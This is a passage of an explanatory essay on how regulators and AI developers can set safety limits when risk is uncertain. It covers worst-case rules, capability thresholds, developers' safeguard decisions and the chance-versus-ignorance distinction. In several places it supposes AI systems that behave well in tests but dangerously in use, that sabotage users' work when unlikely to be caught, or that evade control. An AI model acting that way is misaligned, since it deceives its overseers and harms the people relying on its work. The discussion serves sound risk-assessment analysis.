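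Another method begins with a family of priors, which are the probabilities that different reasonable people might give the theories before seeing the evidence. The regulator updates each prior separately by the usual rule. Take the family in which B's rival theory has a probability between 0.5% and 5%. After 1,000 test runs without harm, the most pessimistic member lowers that probability from 5% to about 0.1%, and the upper figure for B's average harm probability falls from 2.0×10⁻⁴ to about 5×10⁻⁶. About 180 clean runs would be enough to bring it below the limit. (As before, this assumes that B behaves in tests as it does in use.)

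The family has to leave out the most extreme priors. Someone who starts out 99.999% sure of the rival theory will still be 99.95% sure after 1,000 clean runs. If the family includes every prior from 0 to 100%, some member will always remain almost certain of the rival theory, and no amount of testing will narrow the range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that people who start with a very wide range, but not the widest possible, can still learn.

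A regulator may also set a plausibility cutoff and drop every theory whose probability is below it. The table shows the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories.

| Plausibility cut | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 4×10⁻³: fail | 10⁻²: fail |
| 2% | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 10⁻²: fail |
| 5% | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass |

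Raising the cutoff from 0.5% to 2% lowers the figure that the regulator compares with the limit by a factor of 4,000. This reverses the verdict on B, although nobody has learned anything new about B.

Developers can also exploit a cut by dividing theories more finely. C's rival theory has a probability of 3%, which is above a cut of 2%. If C's engineers split it into two slightly different versions and give each 1.5%, both fall below the cut and C passes. The regulator can prevent this by adding up the probabilities of all the theories that exceed the limit before applying the cut. But the rule would then allow these theories a total probability of at most 2%, which makes it a two-part limit with a confidence level of 98%.

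A cutoff based on how well each theory fits the evidence is harder to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to drop priors that made the evidence extremely improbable, though it says the details need more work. For B, a regulator might drop a theory once it makes the test results less than a twentieth as likely as the best theory does. About 750 clean runs would eliminate the rival theory, whether its initial probability was 1% or 3%. However, a theory on which B behaves well in tests and dangerously in use fits clean test results perfectly, so no number of clean runs would eliminate it. Somebody still has to judge whether to include such a theory in the set.

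### From a set to a decision

A credal set does not by itself require planning for the worst. Levi's own rule permits any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Running B is best if the favoured theory is right and holding it back is best if the rival is right, so the rule permits both. To get a strict limit, a regulator needs a further reason to base the decision on the worst plausible theory.

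In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) proposed a two-step rule. Their example is a woman considering bets on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects an even contest, but she knows nothing about either player in another. She might give each player a 50% chance in both matches, but she could sensibly bet on the first match at odds she would refuse on the second.

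She first discards the probability distributions that her information makes too unreliable to take seriously. For the match she knows well, only distributions near 50% remain, while for the other match nearly all of them do. She then finds each bet's lowest expected value over the remaining distributions and picks the bet for which this is highest. The theory assumes that people can rank distributions by reliability. How reliable a distribution must be for a person to keep it depends on how much risk they are willing to take, so two people with the same evidence may keep different sets.

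In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The person must rank every pair of options consistently and must never prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every circumstance. Small changes in the odds must not cause sudden jumps in preference.

The other two conditions are less familiar. "Certainty-independence" means that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never changes which one the person prefers. "Uncertainty aversion" means that if two options are equally good, a random choice between them is at least as good as either. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from an urn of unknown composition. If they toss a fair coin to pick the colour, they have a 50% chance of winning whatever the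 urn contains. They may therefore prefer the coin toss to either bet, whereas someone with a single probability distribution would be indifferent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if they had a set of distributions and ranked options by the lowest expected utility in it:

value of an option = min over P in C of its expected utility under P

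Economists call this maxmin expected utility. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences determine the set C uniquely. But C comes from the person's choices, so it may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as what the evidence leaves open. The theorem shows that the worst-case rule is coherent, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether B's rival theory belongs in C.

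Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule, a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. The more someone trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. For B, the estimate is 4.1×10⁻⁵ and the worst case is 4×10⁻³, so B passes a limit of 10⁻⁴ only if the estimate gets at least 98.5% of the weight. This rule has no jump at a cutoff, but a regulator would have to defend the weight instead of the cutoff.

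### An arbitrary boundary

Critics object that a plausibility cutoff of 1% is no easier to justify than a probability of 1%, so the regulator has only replaced one arbitrary choice with another. Defenders can answer that the exact cutoff often doesn't matter. A passes at any cutoff and C fails at any cutoff up to 3%, so a regulator can judge both with only a rough sense of which theories are serious.

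When a theory's probability is near the plausibility cutoff, though, a small change in that probability can affect the worst-case figure far more than the average. With a cutoff of 1%, raising the probability of B's rival theory from 0.9% to 1.1% increases B's worst-case figure from 10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻³, but its average only from 3.7×10⁻⁵ to 4.5×10⁻⁵.

The regulator could try to justify the cut by the stakes, ignoring a theory only if it adds less than 10⁻⁴ to the average harm probability. The cut would then be 2.5% for B's rival theory and 1% for C's, which is more dangerous. B would pass and C would fail, as they do under a limit on the average, so the set would add nothing. The set adds something only if the cut depends on the quality of the evidence rather than on expected harm. People can often tell a theory with experimental support from one that nobody has reason to believe, even if they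 can't assign a probability to either. They are unlikely to settle a case as close as B's this way.

### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set less precise, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a puzzle from Roger White. A friend takes a fair coin and writes a statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true one on heads. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin in front of a gambler who has no idea whether the statement is true.

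Before the toss, the gambler gives heads a probability of exactly one half. The coin lands with the statement facing up. This side is heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads is now the probability that the statement is true, which for the gambler could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have widened just as much if the denial had come up.

Suppose the gambler can buy a ticket for $40 that wins $100 on heads. Without looking at the coin, the gambler values the ticket at $50 and so expects to gain $10 by buying it. After looking, a gambler who plans for the worst case won't buy the ticket, because it might be worth nothing. A gambler who foresees this would pay up to $10 not to look. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone with a single probability distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid information.

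A safety limit can have the same problem. Suppose half of a system's runs are harmless and each of the others has a 1.6×10⁻⁴ probability of causing harm. The overall probability of harm is 8×10⁻⁵, which is within the limit, so the system passes. The developer then installs a detector that marks one kind of run green and the other amber, but nobody knows which colour marks the harmless runs. The upper probability of harm is now 1.6×10⁻⁴ for a run of either colour. Installing the detector would therefore lead a regulator who judges each run after seeing its colour to forbid them all, although the system is no more dangerous than before.

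Defenders reply that the new evidence is relevant, because people with different opinions about White's statement would reasonably disagree about the coin after seeing the evidence. The wider range represents that disagreement. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore two other responses: changing the rule for updating the set, or allowing only sets that cannot widen in this way.

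A more practical remedy is for the regulator to judge the whole policy in advance. The policy "run the system whatever the colour" has a harm probability of 8×10⁻⁵, so it passes. This removes the penalty for installing the detector, and the developer can then find out what the colours mean. But the regulator must stick to the plan after seeing a colour, even though the worst case then looks unacceptable.

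### When every option fails

If a regulator applies the limit to every option, all of them may fail. Suppose B would replace human operators whose probability of causing the same harm is between 2×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per task. The upper probability is above the 10⁻⁴ limit for both, so the regulator can neither allow B nor keep the humans. If the set of plausible theories is broad enough, this will happen with almost any decision, because someone can always imagine a theory on which doing nothing leads to disaster. The same problem could also arise for AI agents designed to plan for the worst case, such as infra-Bayesian agents, and for the guardrail proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

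Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids the deadlock because it compares options with each other instead of with a fixed limit. The worst case is 10⁻³ for the humans and 4×10⁻³ for B, so the humans keep the job. But if someone proposed a plausible theory on which the humans cause harm in 1 of every 100 tasks, B would get the job. The outcome therefore depends on how hard people have looked for ways each option could cause harm, and they usually look harder at the new one.

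Judging options one at a time can also go wrong. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone may accept either or both of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has a worst expected value of −$10, so a cautious person who considers them separately refuses both. Together they pay $5 however the coin lands. A regulator could make the same mistake with two backup systems if one works only in hot weather and the other only in cold, but can avoid it by assessing them as a pair. Elga concluded that people should have precise probabilities, but later acknowledged that some rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets.

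These replies work only if the regulator compares complete alternatives, including refusing permission. A fixed limit on the upper probability leaves out that comparison. If B would only save its users time, they lose little if it is refused, and the regulator can reasonably insist that B be safe on every serious theory. If B would warn hospital staff of drug overdoses, patients may die without it, so the regulator must also examine the worst plausible theory of the hospital without B.

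## Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A regulator can judge B by its worst plausible theory because B's engineers have a rival theory that puts a number on the risk. Developers of new AI models often have no theory that definite. They may have seen a model solve biology problems that earlier models could not, and suspect that it could help someone make a weapon, but be unable to say how likely that is. The last of the five positions covers this situation. It requires the developer to stop or add protection until it can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and it doesn't require anyone to state a probability.

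Under this rule, A can run because its engineers know its harm probability is within the limit. B and C need protection until their engineers can dismiss the rival theories. Protection can take forms other than refusal, so the rule can avoid some of the deadlock that a strict worst-case limit produces. If filters and monitoring cut the probability of harm fiftyfold, B's harm probability would be at most 8×10⁻⁵ even on the rival theory, and B could run before anyone knew which theory was right. C would need a reduction of more than a hundredfold.

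### The case for acting on ignorance

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The rule for AI goes further by requiring the developer to produce the evidence, as drug regulators require of manufacturers.

The main argument for acting is that some mistakes are permanent. A company can switch off a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't take back a weapon recipe or a stolen copy of a model. A developer can decide by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be, which is also a way to set the confidence level in a two-part limit. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is a thousand times as bad as protecting a safe one, and the protection works, the developer should add it whenever the model has more than about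 a 0.1% probability of being dangerous. Experts who can't agree whether that probability is 1% or 30% would all add the protection, so they don't have to settle on a figure, which was the hardest part of a limit on the average.

One successful test shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failures may only show that the testers didn't find the right prompt or give the model the right tools. A regulator who waits for proof of danger will therefore tend to act late, and will reward developers who find little evidence of danger because they test little. If the burden of proof is on the developer, a developer who tests little has to keep safeguards on the model for longer.

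### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

AI companies apply this rule to what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm. A biological attacker would have to gain access to a capable model, get past its safeguards, follow its advice correctly in a laboratory and release the result, but a capability threshold covers only whether the advice would be good enough.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. But a developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, whereas an estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe may span too wide a range to set a clear threshold.

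The proxy can be wrong in both directions. A model just above the threshold may do little harm if only fifty vetted researchers can use it, while a model just below it may do more harm if a hundred million people can. Nuclear regulators also use a proxy, core damage, but they derived their limit on it from a public health goal. Anterola and colleagues found that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and given little justification.

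Companies' thresholds also differ in how many of the steps leading to harm they cover. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's refers only to what the model can do and DeepMind's refers to expected harm.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. These protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger protections both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it.

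The evidence was suggestive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold, so the tests could still clear some models.

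Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said only that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections, and that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the protections proved necessary, partly to get practice.

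Anthropic then added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that someone would need to copy it). The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, so the company exempted vetted organisations.

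Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw these protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. They have stayed in place, and in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve them.

Anthropic was more definite about the next level up, saying it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not publicly defined those protections. The objection is only partly fair. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had published a higher capability threshold in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It could compare Opus 4 with that threshold before deciding what protections a model above it would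 need. But outsiders could not tell how much evidence Anthropic required to rule a capability out.

### ChatGPT agent

In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI treated the system as High anyway and activated the safeguards for that level.

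OpenAI described its tests as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability. Some scores could also be too high, since an agent with web access can look up an answer instead of working it out. The company published 95% confidence intervals, but they covered only the randomness in repeated attempts at the same problems. Like the confidence limit for the New Mexico waste site, they did not account for the possibility that the calculation measured the wrong thing.

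OpenAI's test results don't explain why it treated ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3, which it had released three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the agent performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The agent's new tools may have made it more dangerous in ways the tests did not measure, or OpenAI may have become more cautious about similar scores.

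The classification changed what OpenAI had to prove. The LessWrong post points out that for the first time, the company's claim that a system was safe rested on its safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities. NTI, a group that works on biological and nuclear threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. OpenAI repeated its reason almost word for word when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August.

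### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a forecast. One of its thresholds is for AI that automates research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. A model would meet this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

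Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, the improvement in one year would be 9², or 81-fold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's assessment changed. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

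On 9 November Anthropic said that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic said there that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic had redacted them.

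Unlike in the Opus 4 case, Anthropic said here that it expected a doubling, which is a stronger claim than being unable to rule one out. If the company had applied the "cannot rule out" standard, METR's view that a crossing was plausible would have been enough to trigger the threshold in July, almost four months before the filing. Still, acting on a forecast has an advantage over waiting for measurements, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test results, developers have already done the research behind it.

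Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy for this threshold lists plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its safeguards. The company had begun acting before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, reached the last of these goals on 6 October.

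*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The plans listed for the research threshold do not include such a pause, though the policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), presented the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps towards legislation that would, among other things, set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

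### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's current policy is less binding than the one it applied to Opus 4. The company used to promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

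The recommendations ask a developer to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold. For AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, Anthropic suggests that a simple argument may be enough while the risk is "merely plausible", and that developers will need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The developer bears the burden of proof but also decides what counts as proof. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge.

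OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "High" capability level needs such safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels", with tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches one.

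All three companies say that much depends on what their rivals do. DeepMind says its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations take similar ones. OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to the risk from other developers' existing models. A company could therefore accept that it can't rule out a danger and still release the model, arguing that the danger would exist without it.

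### Margins and definitions in public rules

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, based on capabilities and possibly other factors, and state which tiers are acceptable. When they judge a model, they must include a safety margin that allows for tests that miss capabilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. For example, a developer that believes a score of 80% on a test marks a dangerous capability might act at 60%.

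The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and Anthropic's experience shows why a number is hard to set. An early version of its policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because it could not predict one confidently with its techniques. A fixed buffer also runs out sooner when progress is faster. A sixfold buffer lasts about ten months at ninefold growth a year and about five months at 81-fold growth.

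California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and gives no probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from an incident in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. "Material" suggests some minimum likelihood, but lawyers could argue over whether a danger that nobody can rule out is material.

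California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds, and to follow what they publish. The law can turn a company's "cannot rule out" standard into a legal duty, but it doesn't require any company to adopt one. Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning in its own policy and covers the legal definition in a separate document. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53.

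Raman and colleagues also recommend margins of safety, and favour "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for better data. When a risk estimate is an interval, they would let an assessor compare either its mean or its upper end with the limit. This choice can change whether a system passes. If a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, its upper end is the 95th percentile, and C passes on that figure but fails on the mean. With a 99% interval, B and C would both fail on the upper end, although B passes on the mean. A developer who could choose the figure after seeing the results could get all three systems approved. A regulator would therefore need to fix both the figure and the width of the interval beforehand.

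### False alarms and the missing standard

A developer that protects every model it can't clear will protect many harmless ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability, and that tests clear none of those 20 but also fail to clear a fifth of the other 980. The developer would protect 216 models, and 196 of them, about nine in ten, would not need protection.

That may still be worthwhile. If missing a danger is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, protection is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%, and a protected model would have a 9% probability of being dangerous. But the ratio depends on the protection. A filter that blocks a few questions about viruses does much less harm than withholding a model that doctors could use, so a developer might reasonably add the filter on a suspicion too weak to justify withholding the model.

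The lack of a stated standard is the more serious weakness. Nobody can prove that a model cannot do something, so "ruled out" has to mean "unlikely enough", and the companies have not said how unlikely. In conventional risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it, people choose the criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk. A company that chooses them afterwards can call the same evidence sufficient for one model and insufficient for another.

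Anthropic ran into this problem with an earlier version of its research threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible compromise, but Anthropic devised it for itself.

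By August Anthropic was instead arguing, in its *Risk Report*, that its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment was "low". These are claims about probability, without numbers. As models become more capable, developers more often have to argue that a model probably won't cause a catastrophe, because they can't say that it couldn't.

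A developer could state how sure it must be to rule out a danger without estimating the probability of harm. If missing a real danger would be a thousand times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the developer should rule out the danger only when it is at least 99.9% sure. Publishing that figure would make the rule a requirement for confidence about a model's capabilities, and outsiders could ask whether the developer's tests justify so much confidence.

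## Whether the two kinds can be told apart

A limit on how often a system causes harm applies to chance, while a requirement to be 99.9% sure of something applies to ignorance. A regulator who sets either has to tell the two apart. Many engineers and statisticians think that whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the choice of model.

### Where the modeller stops

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than by guessing. So even in a coin toss, the usual example of chance, that person's uncertainty was ignorance, which measurement reduced. An analyst who gives heads a 50% probability has decided not to model the physics.

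In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen set out this view for structural engineers. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller's plans. They still thought it useful, because it shows where further work might help. They also warned that ignorance can make random events depend on each other, as it did for the two pumps from one doubtful batch, and that analysts may miss this dependence if they classify the ignorance as chance.

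*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction between chance and ignorance "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". This decision can matter a great deal when analysts estimate earthquake hazards. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of how to make such estimates, compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. Analysts can assume that earthquakes strike at random across a region, or they can model individual faults whose number, position and stress are uncertain. They know so little about the faults that both models give about the same mean hazard. But far more of the uncertainty in the fault model comes from ignorance, so its median and other percentiles are very different. Both models are legitimate, and a decision based on a percentile depends on which one the analysts happened to use.

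Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, insist that the difference is real. They hold that the two kinds come from different sources and have fundamentally different meanings. In their example, the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, and more records improve the estimate. This is compatible with most of what Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wrote, because once engineers have chosen a model of the wind, they can say which part of their uncertainty comes from chance and which from ignorance. The two groups disagree about whether anything other than the model determines that division.

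### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers need formulas for the two kinds of uncertainty, but they disagree about which to use. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 article published through ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other.

In one of its examples, a learner has ruled out all but two theories about a yes-or-no question: the answer is always yes, or it is always no. Some researchers measure ignorance by how much the remaining theories disagree, which makes the learner's ignorance as large as it could be. Others measure it by how many theories remain, which makes it close to zero. B's engineers are in a similar position, because they have only two theories left and the two differ by a factor of 4,000.

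Definitions of chance conflict too. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will leave some error however much data is collected. Some researchers therefore count this error as chance, while others count it as ignorance because a better model would remove it.

Software designed to measure chance and ignorance separately has not done well. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that give a separate estimate for each. In every method, the two estimates ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The estimates of ignorance were about as good as the estimates of chance at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which is supposed to reflect chance. A developer could not use such figures to show a regulator how much of a model's uncertainty is of each kind.

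One difficulty is that people call ignorance "reducible" without saying what would reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple case. A hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. The ordinary data are all fair coin flips unrelated to the switch, but the answer to one other question, which nobody has asked, would reveal its position. The usual definition of ignorance, as uncertainty that more data removes, excludes uncertainty about the switch if "more data" means more coin flips, but the usual formula counts all of it as ignorance.

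Young therefore divides ignorance into the part that more data of the same kind would remove and the part that only a different kind of data would remove. He also proves that a popular measure of ignorance, the disagreement between separately trained models, can shrink to zero while the ignorance remains, because the models can agree when they all lack the same information.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and tie the definition to a decision. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises it, they start from the loss a person expects after making the best available choice. Ignorance is the amount by which that loss is expected to fall after the person collects data according to a stated plan. This definition suits a regulator because anyone who applies it must name the test they have in mind.

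### Chance in a fixed model

After training, an AI model is a fixed set of numbers. If its software always picks the most likely next word, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Most services add some randomness by sampling among the likely words, and users send many different prompts. These account for most of what a tester would call chance.

Suppose B has no random sampling and the rival theory about it is true. The harm probability of 1 in 250 then means that one in 250 of the tasks people give B leads to harm, and would do so every time it was repeated. If an attacker found one of these tasks and kept submitting it, the frequency of harm in those runs would be 100%, although B had not changed. A limit on chance therefore has to specify the tasks as well as the system.

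A hidden disposition is different because a particular model either has it or lacks it. For example, a flaw in training might leave a model inclined to sabotage its users' work whenever it is unlikely to be caught. An engineer who gives a 1% probability that a particular model has this inclination is describing the evidence, and should not expect the inclination to appear in one run out of a hundred. The 1% could be a frequency only across models, if one in every hundred that developers train this way has the flaw.

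Experiments on AI models often measure a frequency that doesn't answer the important question. Lohn mentions an analysis in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure is a frequency within the simulation, and experts still don't know how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice. Lohn thinks such studies help to turn ignorance into chance, but that most of this work remains to be done.

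Some facts about an uncertainty are the same whether we call it chance or ignorance. One is whether a feasible study could settle the question before B runs, which determines whether waiting is worthwhile. Another is whether the unknown is the same in every run and every copy of B or different each time. For example, sampling picks new words in each run, but the rival theory is right about all of B's runs or none of them.

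### What a developer gains by relabelling

A developer can exploit a vague boundary between chance and ignorance. B's developer could turn ignorance into chance by describing B as a random draw from many systems built in the same way, of which 1% are dangerous. Under that description, a run has a harm probability of exactly 4.1×10⁻⁵, and no rival theory remains to be considered. C's developer could do the same and get 3.0×10⁻⁴. The table shows how each label affects the figures that a regulator might compare with the limit of 10⁻⁴.

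| Figure compared with the limit | B, doubt labelled ignorance | B, doubt labelled chance | C, doubt labelled ignorance | C, doubt labelled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 10⁻⁶: pass | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail |
| Average | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁶: pass | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail |
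| Worst theory with at least 1% probability | 4×10⁻³: fail | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻²: fail | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail |

B's developer will want to classify the doubt as chance if the regulator uses the worst plausible theory, and C's developer will want to classify it as ignorance if the regulator uses the 95th percentile. Only the average is the same under both labels. This is an advantage of limiting the average, although a developer can still lower it by giving the rival theory less weight.

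*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a forum post, describes the usual distinction between chance and ignorance as a "taxonomy of accountability". In this view, people are responsible for reducing their ignorance, while chance is uncertainty "you've given yourself permission to stop thinking about". Drawing such a line is sometimes good engineering, according to the post. But a developer whose licence depends on where the line falls has a financial reason to classify uncertainty as chance when more work could still reduce it.

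A regulator can make relabelling harder by ruling that anything constant from run to run counts as ignorance. B's developer could not then appeal to a population of similar systems, because the regulator is licensing one system and every run will use it. The parties can also settle the model in advance. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) suggests that they negotiate the main model, the range of alternatives and the performance measures before anyone collects compliance data.

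Another safeguard is to try both labels. Analysts at PNNL, an American national laboratory, set out to check whether a nuclear safety study's conclusions would change if they categorised its uncertainties differently. If the verdict stays the same, nobody needs to argue about the labels. The verdict for B reverses between labels under a worst-theory limit, so the regulator would have to examine the developer's reasons for choosing one.

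### Who gains from a test

Suppose a test could reveal for certain which theory of B is right. B already passes a limit on the average. The test has a 99% probability of confirming the favoured theory, which would change nothing for B's developer, and a 1% probability of confirming the rival, after which B could not run. By testing, the developer would risk having to shut B down and gain nothing from the regulator.

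Under a limit on the worst plausible theory, B cannot run until someone tests it, and there is a 99% probability that the result will allow it to run. If a million runs would earn the developer $100 million, testing is worth $99 million to the developer on average, minus the cost of the test. Under a limit on the average, the same test would cost the developer $1 million in expected income.

The public benefits equally from the test under either rule. If each harmful event costs a million dollars, as in the earlier example, and the rival theory is right, a million runs of B would do about $4 billion of damage. The test therefore avoids about $40 million of expected damage, forty times what it costs the developer in expected income. A developer that had to pay for the damage would have good reason to do the test even under a limit on the average, but less reason if it would go bankrupt long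 before paying $4 billion.

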